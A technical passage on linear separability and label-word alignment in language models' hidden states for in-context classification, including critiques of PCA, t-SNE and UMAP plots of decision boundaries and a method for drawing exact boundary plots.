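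A low probe accuracy doesn't prove that the classes overlap. The probe may have had too few examples or the wrong layer, or the classes may need a curved boundary. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested the last possibility while classifying the failures of medical language models. On Llama-3.1-8B, linear rules reached about 51%, compared with 35% for a random control. A small neural network did no better than the linear rules, so poor separability is the more likely fault there.

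### A limit on accuracy

Yang and colleagues put the three faults into one theorem. For classes A and B and a direction u of length one, they define separability along u as

S(u) = (1/n) (Σ_{i in A} 1[u · h_i ≥ 0] + Σ_{i in B} 1[u · h_i < 0]),

where n is the number of texts and 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. S(u) is the share of texts that a boundary perpendicular to u classifies correctly. The maximum separability S* is its highest value over all directions, and u* is a direction that reaches it. The theorem states that

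accuracy ≤ S*.

If the model chooses only between the two label words, its accuracy equals S(u) with u pointing along E_A − E_B, which can't exceed the maximum of S over all directions. Allowing other words from the vocabulary can only turn right answers into wrong ones.

Accuracy reaches S* if two conditions hold. The first, which Yang and colleagues call output alignment, is that for every text, one of the two label words outscores all other tokens. The second, directional alignment, is that E_A − E_B points along u*. For more than two labels, they replace S* with an average over all pairs of labels, weighted by class size.

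Every boundary in the theorem passes through the origin, because S(u) compares u · h with zero. A trained probe also has an intercept, the number b that shifts its boundary, so its accuracy can exceed S*. In the worked example, the best boundary through the origin is right 86.2% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the best boundary with an intercept. The difference may be smaller in real models, where any nearly constant number in the hidden state can serve as an intercept.

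The bigger problem for diagnosis is that the theorem counts a badly placed threshold as a wrong direction. Qwen2's readout on Subj would count as misaligned, even though batch correction raised its accuracy by 31 points using only a shift.

The limit also doesn't constrain accuracy on the data that Yang and colleagues use. They test at most 1,000 texts per dataset, and even their smallest model, Gemma-2B, has 2,048 numbers in each hidden state. With more numbers than texts, a perfect direction almost always exists, so S* is 100%. In practice, a boundary's accuracy on new texts is what matters.

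The direction u* is also not unique. S(u) changes only when the boundary crosses a hidden state, so a range of directions can give the same accuracy. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, the mean-difference and logistic directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.73 near layer 15, yet both separated the classes almost perfectly.

Probe directions also vary with the training data. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part of the data each time, and compared the two least similar weight vectors. The median cosine between them was 0.84 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.82 on Llama 3.1 8B, while the same comparison for the difference of class means gave 0.99 on both models. A low cosine between a probe and the label-difference vector is therefore weak evidence of misalignment. The accuracy of the label-difference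 vector with its best threshold, as in the third row of the table above, is a safer test.

### Measuring separability and alignment

Since nobody can try every direction, Yang and colleagues use substitute measures. Their separability score is the accuracy of a logistic regression trained on half of the hidden states and tested on the other half. To measure output alignment, they apply the output head to any layer's hidden states and count how often the correct label scores higher than every other token in the vocabulary, which at the last layer is ordinary accuracy.

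The table applies four measures of directional alignment to the label-difference vector and the discriminant's normal vector, both from the worked example.

| Measure | Calculation | Label-difference vector (1, 0.5) | Discriminant (0.25, 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-based | distance between the class means along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within classes | 0.99 | 4.03 |
| Variance-based | share of the total variance that lies along the direction | 74% | 23% |
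| Composite | product of the two measures above | 0.73 | 0.94 |
| Singular | highest absolute cosine with either of the two directions of greatest variance | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| For comparison | accuracy with the best threshold | 69.0% | 97.8% |

Only the mean-based measure shows how much better the discriminant is. The variance-based measure scores the worse direction higher because it doesn't use the labels, and most of the variance in this example is unrelated to sentiment. The singular measure doesn't use the labels either. When the measures disagree, the mean-based one is the best guide to classification.

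Yang and colleagues also report an effective dimension,

(Σ_j λ_j)² / Σ_j λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance along the j-th principal component. If k components share the variance equally and the rest have none, the result is k. In the worked example it is 1.5.

### What demonstrations change

Yang and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, and Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, all from 2023 and 2024. Their six datasets were SST-2, Subj, TREC, and three sets of sentence pairs (RTE, SNLI and CB) in which the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. The prompts contained no instructions.

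On Llama-2-70B, adding eight demonstrations raised accuracy by about 80 percentage points. It changed the separability scores only slightly but changed the alignment measures a lot. On Llama-3-8B, accuracy went from 0.30% to 76.20%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 4 to 24, or choosing demonstrations similar to the text, also improved alignment and left separability nearly unchanged.

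With demonstrations, the hidden states changed in two phases: separability rose quickly in the early layers and then levelled off, while alignment stayed low at first and rose sharply in later layers. To see what happened at the turning point, Yang and colleagues applied the output head to the main directions of variance on SST-2. In Llama-2-70B, this produced unrelated tokens at layer 20, but at layer 21 "negative" was the second most probable token. *Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) reproduced the two phases on SST-2, TREC and news topics. However, it measured alignment by the cosine between a hidden state and the correct label's vector, which can be high even when the hidden state is just as close to the wrong label's vector.

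Yang and colleagues conclude that alignment is the main obstacle without demonstrations. Their evidence supports this because they define alignment broadly enough to include competition from other tokens, but it doesn't show that the boundary between the label words is in the wrong place. Choosing a permitted label at random would be right about 39% of the time on average over the six datasets, so an accuracy of 0.30% is only possible if other tokens nearly always score higher than the label words.

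Llama 3 8B gained much less from demonstrations when only label words were compared. *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Kato and colleagues, 2025) takes the most likely label token as the prediction. On its six datasets, the model scored 50.65% without demonstrations and 68.55% with four. The datasets and prompts differ, so this 18-point gain isn't directly comparable with the 76-point gain above, but the gap suggests that most of the larger gain comes from label words overtaking other tokens.

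Demonstrations can also make two possible labels compete. When Yang and colleagues replaced the labels in the demonstrations with symbols such as "@" and "#", accuracy fell and alignment rose less. On SNLI, tokens for the ordinary labels appeared in Llama-2-70B's main directions of variance at layer 24, while the symbols did not appear until layer 45. The two kinds of token then competed up to the last layers.

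### Previous-token heads and induction heads

Attention heads may explain how alignment arises. At each position, a head gives a weight to every token so far and adds information from the heavily weighted tokens to the vector at that position.

A previous-token head attends mostly to the token just before the current one. An induction head attends to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In the prompt "Dull plot. Sentiment: negative. Great cast. Sentiment:", a previous-token head at the final colon attends mostly to "Sentiment", while an induction head attends to "negative", because that word followed the earlier colon.

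*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) explains that an induction head must choose a token based on what came before that token. A previous-token head in an earlier layer makes this possible by adding information about the first colon to the vector of "negative". The induction head can then match that information with the current colon.

Yang and colleagues scored every head on 50 texts per dataset. For previous-token heads, the score was the total weight on preceding tokens. For induction heads, it was the total weight that a head gives, at the final colon, to the labels in the demonstrations. They then set the outputs of the top 10% of each kind to zero, and did the same with an equal number of random other heads as a control. The results for Llama-2-70B were:

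| Heads removed | Accuracy | Separability | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.57% | | |
| Random | 79.13% | almost unchanged | almost unchanged |
| Previous-token | 33.11% | much lower | lower on the mean-based and composite measures |
| Induction | 2.50% | largely unchanged | much lower on all measures |

They think previous-token heads make the classes separable and induction heads then copy label information to the final colon. Two further tests fit this account. In the first, the prompt had no demonstrations, and so no labels to copy, and removing induction heads had practically no effect. In the second, the model had to name the professions of famous people, but the demonstrations never included the right profession. Removing induction heads then reduced accuracy less than removing previous-token heads did.

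The 2.50% calls for the same caution as the 0.30% above, because both are accuracies over the whole vocabulary. It is so far below guessing that other tokens must have outscored the label words on most texts. Some of the drop may also come from a worse boundary between the label words, but the accuracy alone doesn't show how much. Even the 33.11% without previous-token heads is below the 39% expected from guessing.

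Cho and colleagues ran a related experiment on Llama 3 8B but compared only the scores of the label words. In every layer, they blocked the final position from receiving information directly from the demonstration labels. Accuracy fell by 10 points to about 58%, still above the result without demonstrations. They attribute the remaining accuracy to information that reached the final position by other routes. Their intervention was narrower than removing whole heads and their model was smaller, but the large difference between the results again suggests that much of the drop to 2.50% occurred because other tokens outscored the label words.

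It is also uncertain whether induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. The average output of function-vector heads on a task helps a model answer correctly even when the labels in the demonstrations are shuffled. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy little more than removing random heads did, provided that the strongest function-vector heads stayed. Removing function-vector heads caused a large drop in accuracy.

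The two studies define induction heads differently. Yin and Steinhardt identify them on repeated sequences of random tokens, where only true repetition can guide the head. Yang and colleagues count any head that gives weight to demonstration labels, so their top 10% may include function-vector heads. They also found that adding the summed output of their induction heads to prompts without demonstrations raised accuracy substantially, an effect expected of function-vector heads. The ablation shows that heads focused on demonstration labels matter, but not that they matter because they match repeated tokens.

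### Prompts that don't state the task

Instructions can also make a model produce label words. Pecher and colleagues compared ten minimal prompts per dataset, such as a review followed by "All in all, the film was", with ten that stated the task and the permitted labels. The table shows four of their nine combinations of dataset and base model (a model without instruction tuning). "Accuracy" is the mean label-word accuracy over the ten prompts, with the standard deviation, and "label share" is the average total probability of all label words.

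| Model and dataset | Minimal: accuracy | Minimal: label share | Instructions: accuracy | Instructions: label share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 69.2% ± 7.3 | 2.5% | 85.4% ± 4.3 | 52.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 43.6% ± 14.4 | 7.5% | 57.0% ± 0.6 | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SST-2 | 82.6% ± 5.1 | 0.8% | 77.6% ± 11.9 | 39.2% |
| Llama-2-13B, news topics | 60.5% ± 7.6 | 0.03% | 49.4% ± 3.8 | 6.2% |

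Instructions raised the label share in every row but lowered label-word accuracy in two of them. They reduced competition from other tokens, but that does not necessarily improve the boundary between the labels. In the last row, the label for science and technology had an average probability of only 0.00001 under the minimal prompts. Comparing the four label words still gave the right answer 60.5% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

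The results were different for Llama-2-13B's written answers, where searching the generated text for a news label gave 1.0% accuracy with minimal prompts and 38.5% with instructions. Whether instructions help therefore depends on whether the user needs a written answer or a label-word comparison. For label-word comparison on news topics, adding two demonstrations per class to the minimal prompts helped this model more than instructions did, raising its accuracy to 76.8%.

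The label share needs no labelled data and is useful for a first selection among similar prompts, but it can mislead when the formats differ, as the table shows. Pecher and colleagues found that, within each prompt format, prompts with above-average label probabilities were more accurate in every combination they tested. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.757 for Llama-3.1, 0.532 for Llama-3.2 and 0.337 for Llama-2.

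### Whether the last layers lose the classes

Pecher and colleagues also trained a probe on every layer, using ridge regression, which minimises squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Accuracy was high in the middle layers for both prompt formats, and slightly higher with instructions. It peaked near layer 20, then kept falling until it was near chance. Llama-2's accuracy fell earlier. They conclude that the models can solve the task internally and that the problem starts in the final layers.

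If the last layers really lost the classes, no rule fitted to the last hidden state could work. Yet Hidden Calibration and the probes of Buckmann and Hill both use that state and do well. Cho and colleagues applied two rules at two depths of Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers:

| Layer | Output head | Centroid rule |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 49.29% | 84.27% |
| Last | 66.19% | 83.24% |

The centroid rule lost only one point between layer 34 and the end, while the output head gained 17. Yang and colleagues likewise found that separability levelled off in the later layers but did not collapse.

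The label-word results of Pecher and colleagues also conflict with the idea that information is really lost at the last layer. With instructions, the output head of Llama-3.1-8B classified 85.4% of SST-2 sentences correctly. The head applies a linear boundary to the last hidden state, so a linear boundary that works exists there, and a probe that ends near chance on such data has failed to find it.

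Missing instructions can't fully explain the fall, because it occurred under both prompt formats. Missing demonstrations can't either, because Buckmann and Hill's last-layer probes worked without them. The most likely remaining explanation is the fitting procedure. The numbers in a hidden state typically grow from layer to layer until the final normalisation, so a fixed penalty constrains the probe's weights less and less, and the probe may overfit. Pecher and colleagues don't mention scaling the states or tuning the penalty. Nobody in these studies has tested this explanation, which would only require fitting a centroid rule and a tuned probe to the same last-layer states.

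There may still be a milder decline in separability in the later layers. *StateSwap* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, separability in Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B was strongest in the middle layers and weakened later. The best layer also depends on the classes. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that in Gemma-2-2B, truthfulness is clearest in the middle layers, while sentiment and toxicity become clear later.

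### How prompts reshape the hidden states

Demonstrations and instructions can give similar accuracy while changing the hidden states in different ways. Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues studied this in *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), mainly with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. They had another model write 1,000 sentences, each with one of five emotions, one of five topics and one of five intents, such as sarcasm.

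They measure separability by manifold capacity. The calculation projects the hidden states at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate one class from the rest. If D* is the number of dimensions at which this typically starts to fail, the capacity of P classes is

α = P / D*.

Five classes that stay separable down to 10 dimensions have a capacity of 0.5. If they need 50 dimensions, their capacity is 0.1. Unlike probe accuracy, capacity can still differ between hidden states that are all perfectly separable.

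Instructions gave higher accuracy than five or fewer demonstrations, but even a few demonstrations gave higher capacity at the last token than instructions did. With five demonstrations, accuracy ranged from below 10% to about 60% depending on which examples the prompt contained, while capacity hardly changed. Even the least accurate runs had higher capacity than the instruction prompt. Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that a poor match with the output head causes most of this instability.

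They also count an answer as wrong if any non-label token scores highest. Random guessing among five emotions would be right 20% of the time, so in the worst runs non-label tokens probably often scored highest. A user who sees such swings should first check whether they persist when only the label words' scores are compared.

Swapping the labels in the demonstrations, for example writing "Anger" for joyful sentences, also left capacity about as high as with the correct labels. Accuracy was low with both. Using letters as labels lowered accuracy and also lowered capacity at the last token, so letters seem to make the classes harder to separate, in addition to any mismatch with the output head.

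The effects also differ by position in the prompt. Kirsanov and colleagues averaged the vectors over the tokens of the sentence itself and found that demonstrations made the emotions more separable in early and middle layers. Instructions barely changed these averages and acted mainly at the last token.

In the late layers, adding demonstrations for one set of labels, such as topics, made the last token's hidden states less separable by the other sets of labels. This is a reason to run a separate prompt for each task, or use an earlier layer, when fitting several classifiers to the same texts.

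### The number of dimensions across layers

In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) looked for signs of a decision without fitting any boundary. They estimated the intrinsic dimension of the hidden states in 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe where the states lie, so a curved line has an intrinsic dimension of one even if it spans many principal components.

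One of their estimators compares each hidden state's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. If the states fill d dimensions evenly, the second distance is more than r times the first with probability r^(−d). For example, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away half of the time in one dimension, but only about once in a thousand cases in ten dimensions. The observed ratios therefore give an estimate of d.

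Most estimates of the dimension were between 5 and 37, although each hidden state had 768 to 4,096 numbers. For the vectors that each layer's feed-forward part adds to the hidden state, the dimension typically rose, peaked in the middle layers and then fell. The dimension of the hidden state itself changed more gradually. Accuracy often jumped just after the peak. Adding demonstrations lowered the dimension at the last layer.

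Joshi and colleagues describe this evidence as correlational. Within the Llama family, a lower dimension at the last layer went with higher accuracy, but the link's strength varied greatly between datasets. The link disappeared when they considered all models that performed above the baseline.

A low intrinsic dimension also can't show which fault a classifier has. If all hidden states lay on a straight line perpendicular to the label-difference vector, their intrinsic dimension would be one, and a probe might separate the classes perfectly. But the difference between the label-word scores would be the same for every text, so every text would get the same label.

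## Drawing the decision boundary in two dimensions

Hidden states have too many dimensions to plot directly, so papers often project them onto a plane and draw the classifier's boundary over the points. This line usually isn't the model's real boundary, and it can make a readout with 93% accuracy look no better than guessing.

### What a principal component plot keeps

The usual way to choose the plane is principal component analysis. It subtracts the average hidden state h̄ from every hidden state, then finds the direction along which these centred states vary most. Each later direction is the one of greatest variance among those perpendicular to all the earlier ones. These directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the variance along the j-th one is its eigenvalue λ_j.

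A plot uses the first two directions, p₁ and p₂. If they are the two columns of a matrix P, the hidden state h appears at the point

x = Pᵀ(h − h̄).

No other plane keeps more of the variance, but everything perpendicular to it disappears.

Principal component analysis doesn't use the labels, so the classes may differ mainly along a later component. In the earlier example, where positive reviews average (3, 2) and negative ones (2, 0), the first component is (0.99, 0.16). It accounts for 79% of the variance, but the best threshold along it classifies only 63.0% of reviews correctly. The second component accounts for 21% of the variance, and its best threshold classifies 93.8% correctly.

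### A boundary drawn on restaurant reviews

*Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* uses a plot of this kind to motivate its centroid rule, Hidden Calibration. The researchers built 2,048 prompts from restaurant reviews, each with eight demonstrations, and ran them through OPT-2.7B, a 2022 model from Meta. They plotted the last hidden states on the first two principal components and drew a slanted axis for the label-difference vector, "positive" minus "negative". The label-word boundary, drawn as a line perpendicular to this axis, separates the classes poorly, and the line halfway between the class centroids does better.

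An appendix tries to justify the first line. It projects both the hidden state and a label word's un-embedding vector onto the plane and takes their dot product, which is

(h − h̄) · PPᵀE_a.

It then states that PPᵀ is the identity matrix. If so, the expression would equal h · E_a − h̄ · E_a, and the projection would only shift each logit by an amount that is the same for every text.

That would be correct if P contained all the components. OPT-2.7B's hidden states have 2,560 numbers, so P would be a square matrix with 2,560 columns, and the analysis would only rotate the centred data. When P has only two columns, PᵀP is still an identity matrix (two by two), but PPᵀ is a 2,560 by 2,560 matrix of rank two. Multiplying a vector by PPᵀ keeps the part that lies in the plane and sets the rest to zero. For example, if the plane consists of the first two of three coordinates, PPᵀ turns (0.1, 0.1,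 2) into (0.1, 0.1, 0).

The error is in the preprint and also in the version published in 2025 in the proceedings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

Writing Δ for the label-difference vector E_a − E_b and I for the identity matrix, the correct formula for the margin, the difference between the two logits, is

h · Δ = h̄ · Δ + (h − h̄) · PPᵀΔ + (h − h̄) · (I − PPᵀ)Δ.

The first term is a constant. The second, the visible term, depends only on where the point appears in the plot. The third, the hidden term, depends only on what the plot leaves out. The readout assigns label a when the sum is positive, so no line in the plot can represent its decisions unless the hidden term is negligible. The appendix treats that term as zero and so does not estimate its size.

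The appendix notes that its line is off by a constant. Including h̄ · Δ would put the line where the model's boundary cuts through the principal component plane, and the line would then be correct for hidden states in that plane. But real hidden states lie off the plane, and the plot shows only their projections onto it. Unless Δ lies in the plane, every position in the plot corresponds to hidden states on both sides of the model's boundary.

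The density curves along the slanted axis have the same problem. They show how much the two classes overlap in the visible term, but the model uses the whole margin.

The paper's accuracy results come from the labels each rule gave, not from this plot, and the separate overlap measurement uses the actual label probabilities. Hidden Calibration's measured lead over the label words therefore still holds, but the plot isn't evidence for it.

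### A good readout that looks useless

A three-dimensional example shows how misleading the line can be. Suppose the average hidden state is (0, 0, 0) and the three numbers x₁, x₂ and x₃ are already the principal components, with variances of 100, 25 and about 1. Positive and negative reviews have the same distribution on x₁ and x₂. On x₃, positive reviews average 0.95 and negative ones −0.95, both with a standard deviation of 0.3. Within each class, the numbers are normally distributed and uncorrelated. The label-difference vector is (0.1, 0.1, 2), so the margin is

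0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 2x₃.

For positive reviews, the average margin is 2 × 0.95 = 1.9. Its variance is 0.01 × 100 + 0.01 × 25 + 4 × 0.09 = 1.61, which gives a standard deviation of 1.27. The average is 1.50 standard deviations above zero, so the readout correctly classifies 93.3% of positive reviews and, by symmetry, the same share of negative reviews.

A plot of x₁ and x₂ shows 99% of the variance in the hidden states. But the two classes lie on top of each other, and the label-word line, 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ = 0, splits each class in half. Anyone judging by the plot would estimate the readout's accuracy at 50%.

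Five reviews show what goes wrong:

| Hidden state | True class | Visible term | Hidden term | Margin | Side of the line | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2, 0.95) | positive | 0.7 | 1.9 | 2.6 | positive | positive |
| (5, 2, −0.95) | negative | 0.7 | −1.9 | −1.2 | positive | negative |
| (−10, −5, 0.95) | positive | −1.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 | negative | positive |
| (10, 5, −0.95) | negative | 1.5 | −1.9 | −0.4 | positive | negative |
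| (−15, −8, 0.95) | positive | −2.3 | 1.9 | −0.4 | negative | negative |

The first two reviews appear at the same point in the plot but get different labels. Only the last review is a real error. Across all reviews, 43% lie on the side of the line that contradicts the label the readout gives them.

The share of the margin's variance that the plot shows would have warned the reader. Principal components are uncorrelated over the data used to compute them, so the margin's variance is a sum with one part per component:

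visible share = (λ₁(p₁ · Δ)² + λ₂(p₂ · Δ)²) / Σ_j λ_j(p_j · Δ)².

In the example, this is (1 + 0.25) / (1 + 0.25 + 3.97), or 24%. Papers more often report the share of the data's variance, here 99%, but readers can infer little about the margin from it.

The plot also doesn't show how well a fitted rule could do. A threshold at zero on x₃ alone would be right 99.9% of the time.

### What separation and overlap prove

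A plot on principal components can still prove that classes are separable. If the line w · x + b = 0 separates the plotted points, then the hyperplane

(Pw) · (h − h̄) + b = 0

separates the hidden states in exactly the same way, because w · Pᵀ(h − h̄) equals (Pw) · (h − h̄). The accuracy of the best line in the plot is therefore a minimum for the accuracy of the best hyperplane on the same texts. New texts still need a separate test.

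When the centroid line separates restaurant reviews in the plot, there is a linear boundary that separates those reviews. However, the plot can't show that the label words fail to produce that boundary.

Classes that overlap in the plot may still separate along a dropped component, as in the example. Hartono (2015), in *Dimension Reduction with Non-degrading Generalization*, measured the effect of dropping components on ordinary datasets by classifying each item according to its nearest neighbour. On 2,499 images of handwritten digits, each with 784 numbers, the error rate was 10.0% with all the numbers and 61.2% with two principal components. For recordings of spoken letters, it rose from 17.6% to 74.3%. For iris flowers, which had only four measurements each, it hardly changed, from 4.0% to 3.3%.

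Changes between plots are harder to interpret. For laptop reviews, *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* plots the density of each class along the second principal component alone, and the classes form clearer clusters as the number of demonstrations grows from one to 16. The demonstrations might separate the classes better, or they might only increase the variance along a direction that already separated them, so that it shows up in an early component. The centroid rule's overlap also fell with more demonstrations, which supports the first explanation for this model. But in the models that Yang and colleagues tested, demonstrations barely changed separability.

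### Outlier dimensions

A few extreme numbers in the hidden state can determine the first components. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied ten open-weight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found that the first component alone accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. They trace this to massive activations, huge values in a few positions of the vector that often appear only at certain tokens.

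The concentration can depend on which tokens are plotted. When Delisle and Tan left out each text's first token, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B but stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. This may be why *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found no concentration in the closely related Llama-3-8B, where hundreds of components were needed at every depth. A classifier's plot normally uses only the last token of each prompt, which avoids the first-token problem.

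The last layer is often less extreme as well. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component had a much smaller share of the variance there than in the middle. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, measured six models at the last layer:

| Model | Numbers per hidden state | Effective dimension | Components needed for 90% of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 1.4 | 2 |
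| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 1.17 | 1 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 113 | 309 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 896 | 23 | 335 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1,024 | 31 | 456 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3,584 | 19 | 723 |

A two-component plot of GPT-2 small would show 90% of the variance but miss most of what determines the next token. Quemy removed the variation along those two directions, keeping the average hidden state, and this hardly worsened the model's predictions. Quemy also found that moving the hidden state along the eight directions of greatest variance changed the output probabilities about a fifth as much as moving it the same distance in random directions.

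In the Pythia and Qwen models, two components leave out most of the variance. Even when Quemy kept 32 components in Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 7.1 to 219. These measurements used encyclopedia text. Buckmann and Hill's results suggest that hidden states from a single prompt template may have their variance concentrated in fewer components.

Large values in the hidden states affect the plot only if they vary across texts. Subtracting the average hidden state h̄ removes any value that is large but constant. Without this subtraction, the first component may point towards h̄.

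Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for positions in the last-layer vector whose values are extreme for at least half of all inputs. They found between four and 38 in each of eight models. In most models, these positions raise the scores of common words such as "the". Setting 36 of them to zero in Pythia-12B reduced next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%. OPT-13B, a larger relative of the model in the restaurant-review plot, had only four, and removing them reduced accuracy by 0.2 points. If such positions dominate a component, that component may mostly reflect how highly the model scores common words, which may have little to do with the class.

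Still, deleting outlier dimensions before plotting is risky. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) found that in models fine-tuned for a task, a single outlier dimension could be enough to do the task with few errors. The share of variance in the most variable dimension also differs between models. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), it ranged from 1% to 17% and averaged about 9%.

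Dividing each number by its standard deviation is a milder remedy, but the label-difference vector has to change too. If D is the diagonal matrix of standard deviations, the scaled hidden state is D⁻¹(h − h̄), and the margin is

h̄ · Δ + D⁻¹(h − h̄) · DΔ.

Scaling the hidden states but drawing the original Δ gives a line with the wrong direction, even if the hidden term is zero. Scaling also doesn't guarantee that the first two components separate the classes. In the three-dimensional example, it would give all three numbers a variance of one, so the choice of the first two components would be arbitrary.

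### t-SNE and UMAP

t-SNE and UMAP are two popular methods that often produce plots with clearer clusters. Neither projects the data onto a flat plane, so a hyperplane in the space of hidden states doesn't become a straight line in their plots.

t-SNE begins with the distances d_ij between hidden states. For each point i, it converts them into neighbour probabilities,

p(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²),

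where the sum runs over all points other than i, and σ_i is a scale chosen separately for each point according to how many neighbours the user wants it to have. The method computes similar probabilities from distances in the plot, using a different formula, and moves the plotted points until the two sets match as closely as possible.

t-SNE produces a list of positions for the texts in the dataset but, as Hartono points out, no matrix for placing new points. A decision boundary consists almost entirely of hidden states that belong to no text in the dataset, so t-SNE gives it no position. *InfoClus* (2025) describes UMAP as non-linear and tied to its dataset in the same way. Some versions of both methods can place new points, but the mapping is still non-linear, and hidden states from both sides of the boundary can land in the same place.

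Distances between clusters aren't reliable either. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that datasets with strong and with very weak clusters can have exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding a constant C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the formula above by the same factor, exp(−C / 2σ_i²), which cancels.

Suppose texts in the same class are at distance 1 and texts in different classes are at distance 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20. Texts in different classes are now barely further apart than texts in the same class, but the plot can look the same. In high dimensions this can happen naturally, because independent noise in thousands of coordinates adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance.

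t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. Bergam and colleagues generated two high-dimensional clusters that t-SNE displayed correctly, but adding a single point at the average of the data made the clusters disappear from the plot. They also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as far away from all the others, however extreme it is.

t-SNE is still helpful for a first look, because earlier proofs show that sufficiently well-separated clusters appear as clusters in its plots. But *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) cautions that the relative positions and sizes of the clusters need not match the original data. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), researchers commonly interpret distances between clusters even in plots that don't preserve them.

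### Existing ways to show a classifier's regions

If the data have only two dimensions, one can apply the classifier at every position in the plot and colour the background by the result, as *DeepView* (2019) notes. With more dimensions, each position first needs a corresponding hidden state. *UnProjection* (2021) uses an inverse projection, which turns a position in the plot into a full data point that the classifier can label.

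For a principal component plot, the natural inverse of x is h̄ + Px. Colouring the background using this inverse draws the line where the boundary cuts through the plane. The colours are correct for the reconstructed hidden states but not for the real ones, so in the three-dimensional example, 43% of the reviews would still have a background colour that contradicts their label.

Other methods use the class labels to choose the plane. *Interpretable Visualizations of Data Spaces for Classification Problems* (Jorgensen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combines label information with the general structure of the data in a method for showing classification boundaries. *Linguistic Firewall* (Alsheich, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) uses a discriminant direction for one axis and a principal component for the other. Its classifier predicts whether an AI agent will succeed at a query, and the boundary is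 a hyperplane in 768 dimensions, although the plot shows a curve.

The curved boundary in Alsheich and colleagues' plot comes from a second, non-linear classifier, which they trained on the two plotted coordinates to approximate the regions of the first. They attribute the curvature to the projection, but the projection can't bend a hyperplane. If the boundary's normal vector isn't in the plotted plane, the hyperplane's projection covers the entire plot. Using the original classifier's weight vector as an axis would have made the boundary an exact straight line.

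### How to draw an honest plot

The same solution works for label words. A hyperplane appears as an exact line whenever its normal vector lies in the plotted plane, so the label-difference vector should be one of the axes:

1. Compute the margin h · Δ for each test text and check it against the model's own logits.
2. Put the margin on the horizontal axis. The readout's boundary is then the vertical line at zero. After contextual correction, it is the vertical line at ln(c_a / c_b).
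3. Choose a vertical axis perpendicular to Δ. To show the general structure of the data, subtract from each hidden state its part along Δ and use the first principal component of what remains.
4. Colour each point by the label that the readout actually gave, and use its shape for the true class. With two labels, the colours must change exactly at the line.
5. Add a histogram of the full margin for each class, with the threshold marked.
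6. If the paper also includes a principal component plot, report the visible share of the margin's variance and leave out the boundary unless that share is close to 100%.

In the three-dimensional example, the histogram would have two humps, centred at −1.9 and 1.9, with the threshold between them. The humps would overlap by about 13%, twice the readout's error rate of 6.7%. A reader could see that the readout works and whether moving the threshold would help.

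A plot comparing the readout with the centroid rule should use the part of μ_a − μ_b perpendicular to Δ as its vertical axis. The plane then contains both normal vectors, so both boundaries are exact lines. In the example, the angle between the boundaries is only four degrees, but the readout is right 93.3% of the time and the centroid rule 99.9%. The small angle matters because x₁ and x₂ vary so much. To compare the readout with a probe, the probe's weight vector can replace μ_a − μ_b.

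An axis fitted to labelled examples can overfit, unlike the label-difference vector, which comes with the model. The plot should therefore show only texts that were not used to fit the axis.

Three label words also fit in one exact plot. For restaurant reviews labeled positive, neutral or negative, one axis can show the logit of "positive" minus that of "neutral", and the other the logit of "negative" minus that of "neutral". The readout picks "neutral" where both differences are below zero, and otherwise the label with the larger difference. The three boundaries are straight lines that meet at (0, 0). Four or more labels generally need several plots, one for each pair or group of three.

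## What a successful probe shows about the model

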